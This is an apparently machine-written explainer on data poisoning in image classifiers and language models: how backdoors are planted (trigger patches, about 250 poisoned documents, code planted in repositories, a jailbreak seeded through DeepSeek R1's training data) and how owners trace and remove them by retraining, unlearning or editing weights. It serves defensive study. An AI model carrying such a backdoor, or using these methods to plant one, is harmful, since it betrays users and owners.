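# Removing data poisoning from a trained model: when retraining is needed and what a change in the weights can prove

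## What has to be undone after a data poisoning attack?

Data poisoning is the adding or altering of training records so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It is possible because the people who build machine learning models have not read most of the data they train on. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and large language models, which produce text, both learn from material gathered in bulk from the web, and anyone who can get a record into the collection gets a small say in the result. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report a case from 2025: a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, the text went into the training of the language model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. (Their source is a write-up that Pliny co-authored, so some caution is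 in order.)

An owner who discovers a data poisoning attack can train a new model without the poisoned records, or alter the existing model and argue that the threat is gone. Retraining a large language model is very expensive, so altering the existing one is tempting. Whether that is enough depends on what has to be undone, which in turn depends on how a training record affects a model.

### How a record ends up in the weights

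A neural network is a stack of layers of simple computing units, called neurons, and the weights are the numbers on the connections between them. Training, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe it, begins with random weights. The training program takes a record, runs the model on it and computes the loss, a number for how far the output is from the right answer. Then it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a small step the opposite way:

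wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ, xₜ)

Here wₜ is the weights after t steps, xₜ is the record in use, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small constant. Training repeats this step many times.

A poisoned record does nothing more exotic than this. It nudges the weights, like every other record. The trouble is that the program computes the next gradient at the nudged weights, so the next step depends on the poisoned record too, and so does the one after that. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out what this does to the final weights. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the procedure just described.) After two steps the weights are roughly

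w₂ ≈ w₀ − η g₀ − η g₁ + η² H₁ g₀

where g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the two records at the starting weights, and H₁ measures how the second record's gradient changes as the weights change. Suppose the first record is the poisoned one. The owner can compute its own term, η g₀, and add it back. But the last term multiplies the poisoned record by an innocent one, and there is no sense in which it belongs to only one of them. After t steps, the largest group of mixed terms holds t − 1 that involve any given record, even if training used that record only once. Computing them costs about as much as the whole training run when records go in one at a time, or a b-th part of it when they go in batches of b. And that is the bill for one record, with the smaller terms left out.

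The record's influence may also be spread across the model's layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*. They gave a random wrong label to 10% of the training images, so that the model could only learn those labels by memorising them, and measured the size of the gradient that each group of images produced in each layer. In every layer, the gradient from the mislabelled images was about as large as the gradient from the other 90%. They then reset a single layer to its starting values and retrained only that layer, on clean images. For most layers, the model still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen those images.

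A more hopeful result from the same experiments is that switching off a few neurons, often around five, was enough to change the model's answer for a single memorised image. But those neurons were scattered over several layers, and the search for them starts from that image. It's also unclear how far the result applies to a backdoor, where many poisoned records teach one shared pattern and the model doesn't have to memorise any single record.

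### What attackers want

The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, divides poisoning by the attacker's aim. Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse in general. In an early example, attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from ordinary email. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages, until it was no longer worth using.

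Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. An attacker who wants one malicious program to pass a malware scanner could add several close copies of it to the training data, labeled "harmless". If the attacker can't set the labels because an antivirus engine assigns them, they can use a subtler version that changes only the files. The labels stay correct, so an inspector who checks them will find nothing wrong.

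A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The classic demonstration is BadNets, from 2017. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) use a simple form of it in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They add a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels to the bottom right of some training images and relabel all of these images as one class. The trained model then assigns any picture with the patch to that class and treats other pictures normally. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) list hostile language, refusals on chosen subjects and malicious code among the behaviours that an attacker can attach to it. In experiments, about 250 poisoned documents have been enough to create a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about a future "secret loyalty", which would serve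 the attacker without a trigger.

Availability poisoning shows up in ordinary performance figures, as NIST notes, so the owner can use those figures to check whether a repair has worked. A well-made backdoor barely affects them, so the model will score well after a repair whether or not the backdoor has been removed.

### Two meanings of "removal"

Removing the poison from a model can mean making its weights no longer depend on the poisoned records, or it can mean stopping the model from showing the bad behaviour. The two are easy to confuse. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing training data and suppressing outputs. The paper is mostly about privacy and copyright law, but the distinction applies equally to poisoning.

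Removal in the first sense means that the record was never in the model's training data, so it cannot have affected the weights. The straightforward way to achieve this is to train a new model without the record. The new model may still produce the removed content, however, because it can learn from similar data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a retrained language model may still produce because it has learned from other phone numbers what phone numbers look like. They also give a real case. The builders of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse among them. When asked for Mickey Mouse, it still produces something that looks very much like him, apparently because the training data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

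If some poisoned records go unfound and stay in the retained data, a model trained from scratch on those data can learn the same behaviour again. Goel and colleagues base their argument on this problem. An owner who has found every poisoned record can expect more from retraining than someone trying to remove a copyrighted character such as Mickey Mouse. The character appears all over the web, whereas a strange trigger phrase tied to a strange response probably appears only where the attacker put it. Retraining is less promising when clean data also teach the planted behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

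Suppression can stop a model from showing a behaviour in tests but leave what produced it in the weights, so some other input may still bring the behaviour out.

Whether the victim of an attack needs independence from the poisoned records or only suppression of the bad behaviour depends on the attack. Bourtoule and colleagues, who are concerned with the legal right to have personal data deleted, set poisoning aside, arguing that independence is far stricter than the problem requires and that repairing the lost accuracy would be enough. That is reasonable for a ruined spam filter but not for a backdoor, which may not have reduced accuracy and may cause a behaviour the owner doesn't know to test for. Independence is attractive here because it would cover behaviours that nobody has thought of. However, it requires a complete list of the poisoned records, while suppression requires some knowledge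 of the behaviour, and many owners will have neither.

### What the owner knows, and what the attacker controlled

The list of identified poisoned records matters most. Goel and colleagues write α for the share of the poisoned records that the owner has identified. At α = 1, retraining without them gives the best outcome available. α will usually be well below 1, because owners can carefully inspect only a random sample of a huge dataset, and so they find only a random sample of the poison. They can sometimes use these examples to find the rest if the manipulation is crude. But results in learning theory suggest that this may be impossible when the examples are few, each record consists of many numbers and the attacker has hidden the change well. In one of Goel and colleagues' experiments, the owner has 500 identified images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. At α = 0, the owner may have only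 a tip-off or an odd output, and can't use methods that start from identified poisoned records.

An owner who knows the trigger can activate the backdoor at will and measure the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted) before and after a repair. Without the trigger, a clean test result is little evidence that the backdoor is gone. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, but NIST points out that they generally assume a fixed pattern. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to natural-looking reflections or to a pair of sunglasses.

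A checkpoint saved before the poisoning can be more useful than any removal method. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that there is no efficient way to calculate how much one record changed the weights, so the owner can't reverse the training and needs a saved copy. The copy is only useful if the owner also knows when a poisoned record was first used in training.

The repair also depends on what the attacker could change. Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who can add records to the training data but cannot see or change the other records or control training. NIST also describes attackers who alter the training code, the finished weights or the structure of the network. If the attacker changed the training code, retraining on clean data is not enough, because rerunning that code may plant the backdoor again.

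### The repairs, from cheapest to dearest

An owner has roughly five options:

1. Edit the weights: change some of them directly by a formula, with no further training.
2. Fine-tune: train the existing model a little more, usually on a small clean dataset, and hope that the bad behaviour fades.
3. Unlearn: use the identified poisoned records to push the model towards what it would have been without them.
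4. Return to a checkpoint: reload weights saved before the poisoning and repeat the training from there on cleaned data.
5. Retrain from scratch: throw all the weights away and repeat the whole training on the retained data.

The order is only approximate. Going back to a checkpoint takes very little compute if the poison entered training last week, but nearly as much as full retraining if it entered at the start.

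NEEDLE, a method from Kim and colleagues, is an example of a repair that takes little computation. It requires the owner to know the trigger. The owner runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, records the activations (the internal signals passing through each layer) and subtracts one average from the other. After some cleaning up, the difference gives a direction, b, associated with the backdoor. If W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, the edit changes W so that bᵀW = 0, which means the layer can no longer write anything along b through that matrix.

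Removing only the backdoor direction made harmful answers more common. That direction overlapped with the directions the model uses when it refuses dangerous requests, so NEEDLE holds four refusal directions in place while it removes the backdoor. In the paper's own tests, NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences compared, and 0% on attacks that insert malicious code.

Those are good results for a method that involves no training, but they come from a preprint, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning and knew each trigger. More importantly, the method uses neither the poisoned records nor a clean model, so the results show only that the model's behaviour changed, not whether the edited weights still depend on the poison.

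### Distance moved and distance to clean

An owner who has altered the weights may want to cite the size of the change as evidence that the repair worked. This size is the distance moved, ‖w_repaired − w_poisoned‖, which is how far the repaired weights lie from the poisoned weights. It is different from the distance to clean, ‖w_repaired − w_clean‖, which is how far the repaired weights lie from those of the clean retrained model, trained from the start with no poisoned records in the data. The bars denote straight-line distance, computed over all the weights at once.

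Two repairs can move a poisoned model the same distance and leave it at different distances from the clean retrained model. If models were points on a map, with the clean model ten miles east of the poisoned one, a repair that moved the poisoned model ten miles east would reach the clean model. A repair that moved it ten miles west would leave it twenty miles away, which is worse than doing nothing. A real model can move in millions or billions of directions, not just two.

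Distance moved is easy to compute because the owner has both sets of weights. Distance to clean, which Thudi and colleagues call verification error, is awkward to measure because it requires the clean retrained model, and an owner who had that model could simply use it. C is also not really a single point, because training twice on the same data, in the same order and from the same starting weights, can produce different weights due to tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

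Even an exact measurement of the distance between the repaired weights and those of a particular clean model would need careful interpretation. As that distance approaches zero, the two models' outputs on any fixed set of inputs converge, though how close the weights must be varies from model to model. But models with identical outputs can also have weights that are well apart. For example, shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same, so no test of behaviour could distinguish the new network from the original.

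## When does retraining from scratch remove the poison, and when does it come back?

A training run produces a model from starting weights, training code, data and some randomness. If the attacker's records have influenced none of these, they can't have influenced the model. So retraining from scratch works as long as the owner has removed every poisoned record and nothing else that goes into the new run carries their influence. Most owners will fail to meet this condition because they have missed some of the records.

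### Retraining with an incomplete list

Goel and colleagues measured how much manipulated data an owner can miss and still remove the poison by retraining. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard datasets that each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They manipulated some of the images, removed between 10% and 100% of the manipulated ones, and retrained from scratch on the rest.

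One manipulation applied the white-patch backdoor to 1% of the images. The other used no trigger. Instead, the researchers swapped the labels on half the images in each of two similar classes, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, so that the model would confuse them.

With the swapped labels, retraining helped more as the owner identified more of the bad images. With the backdoor, retraining didn't help at all when the owner identified less than 80% of the bad images, and the backdoor survived even at 80%. Results were much the same on PCam, a set of medical scans in which the model has to spot tumour tissue.

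The backdoor comes back because the poisoned images the owner misses are enough to plant it by themselves. One per cent of 50,000 images is 500, so an owner who finds 80% of the poisoned images leaves 100 in the data. Those 100 are 0.2% of the training set, and Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when the whole attack was that size. The clean data doesn't counteract them, since no clean image shows the patch with a correct label. When the attack swaps labels instead, every correctly labelled cat counteracts it, which is probably why partial removal helped there.

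Incomplete removal is also a concern for language models. If about 250 documents can create a backdoor, an owner who finds and removes 90% of 5,000 poisoned documents still leaves 500, twice as many as the attacker needed.

### How an edit can beat retraining

In the same experiments, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when the owner had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. SSD involves no training. It estimates how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, once on the identified poisoned images and once on the training data as a whole, and shrinks the weights that matter far more to the poison. Write Fᵢ for the importance of weight θᵢ to the identified poison and Dᵢ for its importance to the whole dataset. The edit is then

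θᵢ → θᵢ · min(λDᵢ / Fᵢ, 1), if Fᵢ > kDᵢ

and all other weights stay as they are. The threshold k controls how many weights change, and λ controls how much. With λ = 1, a weight that is 100 times as important to the poison as to the dataset shrinks to a hundredth of its value.

The missed images are still in the data used to compute Dᵢ, but they are too small a share to affect the average much. More importantly, SSD never trains on them, so they can't reintroduce the backdoor. The identified images are enough to find the backdoor's weights because the same weights link the patch to the wrong class in the missed images too.

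Goel and colleagues' measurements of the weights support this. A few weights had an importance ratio of around 800 for the backdoor, while the highest ratio for the swapped labels was under 200 and no small group of weights stood out. SSD failed completely on the swapped labels.

SSD also damages the model. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reports that ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 5.68 percentage points in these experiments, and occasionally by as much as 20. The paper attributes the damage to weights whose estimated importance to the whole dataset is close to zero. A small error in such an estimate produces a huge ratio, and SSD then shrinks a weight that the model needed. Potion uses a different measure of importance that produces fewer extreme values.

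It also has a new rule for when to stop. The search lowers the threshold k step by step and checks after each edit how often the model still gives the identified poisoned images the attacker's label. It stops when that rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value. It shouldn't continue to zero, because some of the patched images really do belong to the attacker's chosen class, and the model would get those wrong only if the edits had damaged it.

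Schoepf and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR backdoors with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. "Poison healed" is the accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison.

| Repair | Poison healed, 10–100% identified | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) | Poison healed, one image identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% |
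| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% |
| Retraining from scratch | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% |
| No repair | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% |

The 40.68% for retraining is an average over runs in which the owner had found anywhere from a tenth of the poison to all of it, and the results varied widely (the standard deviation is 32 points). When all the poison has been found, retraining is the standard against which the table measures the other methods. Potion's advantage comes from the runs in which the owner had found only some of the poison, so the average doesn't show that retraining is generally the worse repair.

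That advantage depends on several assumptions. The identified images have to be representative of the rest of the poison, so an owner who finds only one of an attacker's two triggers has no reason to expect the other to go away. The backdoor has to depend on a fairly small set of weights. The poison has to be a small share of the data, or it will distort the average. The list has to contain only poisoned records, since the edit treats everything on it as poison.

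Schoepf and colleagues also tested Potion on a larger type of image model and on triggers that move between corners or cover the whole picture, but not on language models. Where Potion works, it only suppresses the behaviour.

### When the list is complete and the poison still returns

Removing every poisoned record from the dataset isn't enough if the influence of those records gets into the new run some other way.

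A reused base model is the simplest example of how poison can return after retraining. Many organisations fine-tune a base model that someone else trained instead of training a language model from random weights, so "retraining" may only mean fine-tuning the same base model again. If the poison was in the base model's training data, the backdoor is already there when fine-tuning starts, and cleaning the fine-tuning data won't remove it. Restarting from a checkpoint saved after the poisoning has the same problem.

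Poison can also return through synthetic data, because developers often train new models on text that an older model wrote. If the older model had a backdoor that makes it write insecure code, some of that code may be in the synthetic data, and the owner can look for it. Poisoned text that looks innocent is harder to find.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that such text can pass on a trait. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same procedure could transmit broadly harmful behaviour. In these experiments, it worked only when teacher and student shared a base model. According to Nature Asia, the authors acknowledge that the traits they chose were simple and that it is unclear how more complex ones would fare.

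Researchers have since disagreed about when this effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, and asked it for its favourite animal. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, 50.4% did at rank 32, but only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512.

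The effect also depended heavily on context. At rank 32, it dropped to 12.9% when the researchers left out the standing instruction that had opened every training example. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an add-on. That's reassuring for an owner who retrains fully, but Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI hasn't published how its fine-tuning service works.

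*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes why a shared starting point would matter. In this theory, the teacher's trait shifts its number sequences in ways that mean nothing by themselves, and a student can link the shift to the trait only if its internal structure is similar to the teacher's. The theory would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

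But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied these conditions one by one and reports that teacher and student don't need the same starting weights, training data, size or architecture. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors can transfer too. In some of its experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which contain more information than the text alone, and the strength of the transfer varied between runs.

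The risk is probably highest for an owner who returns to the same base model and fine-tunes it on text that the poisoned version generated. Starting from new random weights should lower the risk, though the latest results make that less certain than it seemed in 2025. It is safer to treat everything the poisoned model generated as poisoned, and to remove it or have a clean model generate it again.

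Finally, the owner may collect the poison again, because deleting records from a dataset does not remove them from the websites and code repositories they came from. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, assume an attacker who plants code in public repositories and makes those repositories look popular so that developers will include them. A new crawl would pick up the same files, along with any copies that other people have since made. An owner who updates the dataset before retraining therefore has to exclude the poison by its content as well as its address.

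### Tracing a bad output back to its source

Because so much depends on the list of poisoned examples, researchers have looked for ways to complete it. The method in *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs only one image that the poisoned model gets wrong.

It builds on influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a given output. The score is, up to its sign,

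∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(record)

where the two gradients show how the loss on the output and the loss on the record change with the weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss. A large score means that learning from the record also pushed the model towards the output. Poisoned records ought to score highest, but in large networks the estimates are noisy and plenty of clean records score highly too. Δ-Influence therefore looks at how the score changes:

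1. Start with the poisoned model, its training data and one image that shows the attack.
2. Make several altered copies of the image. Each gets a random new label and a change such as a blur, a rotation or a shift in colour.
3. Compute every training record's score for the original image and for each copy.
4. Flag the records whose score drops sharply for nearly all of the copies.
5. Remove the flagged records and retrain, or use another removal method.

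The alterations break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the poisoned records' scores drop sharply. A clean record's score may also drop sharply on some copies, but rarely on nearly all of them.

Li and colleagues tried three attacks. The first adds a patch in the corner of an image, like the backdoor above. The second, the frequency trigger, spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, makes invisible changes to correctly labelled images so that the model will misclassify one particular picture.

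| Attack | Poison found, CIFAR-10 | Flagged images that were poisoned, CIFAR-10 | Poison found, CIFAR-100 | Flagged images that were poisoned, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 99.1% | 17.6% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Frequency trigger | 100% | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

After retraining without the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases, compared with three cases for the best rival method.

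Most of the flagged images were clean, however. Judging by the percentages, Δ-Influence discarded between 900 and 4,300 images per run to remove 500 or fewer poisoned ones. Retraining still worked well because it had only slightly less data to learn from. SSD also removed the poison, but the model lost a lot of accuracy because SSD shrank weights that mattered for the clean images. Retraining is therefore the better repair when the list wrongly includes clean images, and SSD is better when the list misses poisoned ones.

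Removing a flagged set that contained only 19.4% of the poison was enough to stop the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10. Because this result was surprising, Li and colleagues checked it by removing the other 80.6% instead, and the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images made the attack work. They may be right, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the flagged set also contained thousands of clean images and the other set contained none. Either way, the share of poison an owner has found is a poor guide to whether retraining will succeed. The frequency trigger, by contrast, survived unless the owner removed nearly all of its images.

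The method may work less well for an owner who has found a poisoned training record but never seen the model misbehave. When the researchers started from a known Witches' Brew training image, the method worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. All of these tests were on image classifiers, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of a blur and a new label would be for a paragraph of text.

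### Tracing insecure code

Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for language models that complete code. It starts from one bad completion that a user reported and searches the fine-tuning data without using gradients.

First, a language model (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) reads the completion and writes a structured summary of what makes it unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names. A smaller model then compares the unsafe snippet with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 closest files. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks whether each of those files contains the same unsafe behaviour.

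The researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for one attack that needs more. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any main test, while most rival methods missed over half. With the traced files removed, the attack worked on at most 3% of prompts. A search took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer remained accurate with 8 million clean files and against attackers who padded their code with filler or added comments to mislead GPT-4.1.

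CodeTracer's reported false positive rate of 0.00 makes it look slightly better than it is. In one test, it flagged 40 clean files out of 80,000, which rounds to zero. But there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. Losing 40 clean files hardly matters for retraining, but a false flag would matter a good deal to someone accused of planting the file.

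The tests covered three kinds of insecure code: rendering web templates unsafely, turning off certificate checks and opening a network service to every connection. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three are common in ordinary code, so the false positive rate means little unless the clean files included enough code of these kinds.

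CodeTracer also assumes that users report honestly and that the base model is clean, and it wasn't tested on poison in a base model's training data. It looks for training files that resemble the bad output, so it would be unable to trace a behaviour that a model had learned from number sequences.

### Learning the poison in order to find it

Δ-Influence and CodeTracer both need an example of the model misbehaving, but HARVEY, from *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), needs only the dataset. It relies on the model usually learning a backdoor faster than the real task, because a fixed pattern is easier to recognise than an object such as a cat.

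HARVEY first trains a model briefly on the whole dataset and sets aside the half of the images that the model has learned best. It then trains a new model on this suspicious half while making it unlearn the other half. The new model learns the backdoor well but does badly on everything else.

The images whose labels this model still predicts confidently become the new suspected set, and the process repeats for 20 rounds. By then the set also contains many clean images from the attacker's target class, so HARVEY uses the first-round model, which still has some ability to recognize ordinary images, to identify them and return them to the clean set. The final model is trained from scratch on the images HARVEY classifies as clean.

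Across six attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images. Between 50% and 99.5% of the images it rejected were poisoned. The final model's attack success rate was always below 2%, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Where HARVEY missed the most poison, about 70 of 5,000 poisoned images remained, yet the attack worked only 1.2% of the time. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, only slightly more leftover poison was enough to preserve the white-patch backdoor. The attack that HARVEY missed most bends the image very slightly instead of adding a patch, and a model may well need more examples to learn it.

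In HARVEY's main tests, five of the six attacks poisoned 10% of the data. That is ten times the share in Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests, and far more than an attacker on the open web could realistically poison. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested lower rates, with good results. When they tried to defeat HARVEY by filling the dataset with copies of one clean image, the attack success rate stayed below 3%, but ordinary accuracy fell.

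The tests of HARVEY covered only backdoors in image classifiers. HARVEY would probably miss swapped labels, because a picture of a cat labeled "dog" is harder to learn than a normal picture. Running time is another obstacle for large models. Including the final training run, HARVEY took about 1.8 times as long as training once.

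## How much of the training has to be repeated?

Going back to a checkpoint saved before training reached the first poisoned record removes the poison as completely as retraining from scratch, because the training up to that point never used it. Both are forms of exact unlearning, which produces a model that has never trained on the removed records.

### Going back to a checkpoint

To tell which checkpoints came before the poison, the owner needs a log of the order in which training used the records.

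The checkpoint should contain the optimizer state as well as the weights. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, computes each step using running averages of past gradients. Past records affect these averages, so the averages must also come from before the model trained on the poisoned records.

That is enough for a clean model, but an owner who wants to reproduce one particular clean run exactly has to log much more. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the records in each batch, the random seed, the learning rate and the points at which the weights changed, and fixed the software and hardware. To remove a record, he replaced it with a dummy that had no effect on the loss and left the rest of the run unchanged.

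One test removed a random 5% of the records from a training run on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. The replayed run matched a separate reference run on all 2.78 billion weights and on the optimizer state. The log took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a single checkpoint. But the two runs shared most of their code, so the match doesn't rule out a bug in that code. All the tests used a single GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training), and the method works only if a log was kept during the original training.

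An owner could also delete the records and close the gaps in the batches. The result is just as clean as the replayed run, since neither uses the deleted records, but the weights are different. On a smaller Pythia model, deleting 20 records this way gave weights at a distance of 3.24 from those of the replayed run.

Abdullah X had to repeat only 41% of the smaller model's training run when the removed records all came late in the run. For the random 5%, he had to replay the run from the start, which took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

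### Poison in fine-tuning and poison in pretraining

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, which takes most of the computation, and then fine-tune it on smaller datasets. If only the fine-tuning data is poisoned, the pretrained model is already a checkpoint from before the attack.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor of this kind by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The model's owner can reload the original Llama and repeat the fine-tuning on clean data, but also has to repeat any later stages that built on the poisoned one. The fine-tuning can take very little compute. One of Abdullah X's runs, on a smaller Llama model, took 29 minutes on one GPU.

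Poison in the pretraining data takes much more computation to remove. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered 250 poisoned documents at random through the pretraining data of models with up to 13 billion weights. These documents divide the run into 251 stretches of equal expected length, so the first document should turn up after about 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%. Even with a checkpoint just before that document, the owner has to repeat the other 99.6%.

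If m poisoned records fall at random positions in a single pass through the data, the owner has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average. That is half the run for one record and 95% for 20. With 250 records, the chance that the first 1% of the run contains no poison and can be kept is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. For the first 10%, the chance is about 4 in a trillion.

An owner who only wants to stop the behaviour might be able to go back less far. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to create their backdoor, and with 250 in the data, the hundredth should arrive about 40% of the way through. A checkpoint from shortly before then may not have the backdoor yet, and clean training from there might never produce it. But this is an extrapolation from one kind of attack, and the final weights would still depend on the poison. (Rewind-to-Delete, a method that also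 restarts from a checkpoint that has already seen the unwanted data, comes with a statistical guarantee.)

The owner can also train on the least trusted sources last, so that most of the run is safe to keep if one of them turns out to be poisoned. But any poison the owner never discovers will then have less clean training after it to weaken it.

### What a second run costs

Repeating 99.6% of a training run costs almost as much as the whole run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are uncertain and cover only hardware and energy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the GPT-6 Astra run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

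Retraining is still much cheaper than developing the model was, because the owner doesn't have to repeat the experiments that came before the final run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for released models. The largest developers could probably afford a second run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But a second run would take chips away from other work, and few smaller organisations could pay for one.

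### Splitting the data in advance

SISA training, from Bourtoule and colleagues, makes later removal cheaper by limiting how far each record's influence can spread. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the dataset at random into shards, so that each record is in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of gradients or weights between them.
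3. Divide each shard into slices and add them one at a time. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the owner saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
4. To classify an input, run all the models and take a majority vote.

To remove a record, the owner finds the model that trained on it, reloads the checkpoint saved before the slice containing that record, and retrains from there without the record. The other models stay as they are.

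With 20 shards, removing one record takes about one-twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Slicing reduces the computation by at most another factor of 1.5 on average, because almost every removal requires repeating the last rounds of training, which use nearly all the slices and take the most computation.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Their datasets included Purchase, a set of shopping records; SVHN, photographs of house numbers; and ImageNet, over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

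| Dataset | Records removed | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. The loss is large because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, which leaves few examples of each class. Starting every model from the same pretrained base reduces the loss. In a test with ten shards on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the model's first guess fell by about 4 points. But any poison in the shared base would be in all ten models.

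The speed-up also disappears quickly as the number of removed records grows. With N records in S shards, removing K of them at random means retraining on an expected

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

records, before any savings from slicing. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit is gone once K exceeds about three times the number of shards, which is only 60 records for 20 shards.

The 250 poisoned documents are well past that point. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95²⁵⁰, about 3 in a million, so the owner will almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Slicing doesn't help much, because each shard holds 12 or 13 poisoned documents on average and the first usually falls in an early slice, so the saved checkpoints avoid only about 1% of the work. For half the shards to be free of poison, the owner would need about 360 shards, each with too little data to train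 a good language model.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) adds that SISA's guarantee assumes the choice of records to remove doesn't depend on the trained models. After a poisoning attack, the choice usually does depend on them, because the owner often finds the records by investigating the model's bad outputs. This weakens the strict claim that the result is statistically the same as retraining from scratch, but it doesn't reintroduce the removed poison, since none of the final models has trained on a removed record.

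### Keeping each source in one shard

SISA requires much less retraining if the poisoned records are all in the same shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records most likely to need removal. They tested this on SVHN by pretending that the images came from three countries whose residents asked for deletion at different rates. Grouping reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

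For poisoning, it is natural to group the data by source, so that everything from one website, code host or contractor is in the same shard. If the 250 documents all came from one website, the owner would retrain one of the 20 models, which is about 5% of the work if the shards are equal in size. But an attacker who posts on ten sites may reach ten shards, and other people may copy the poisoned text elsewhere.

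Grouping also concentrates the poison. Spreading 250 poisoned documents across 20 shards would put 12 or 13 in each, probably too few to create the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, but 250 in one shard would be enough. The other 19 models could still outvote the poisoned one, and voting among separately trained models is itself a defence against poisoning.

### Language models built from removable parts

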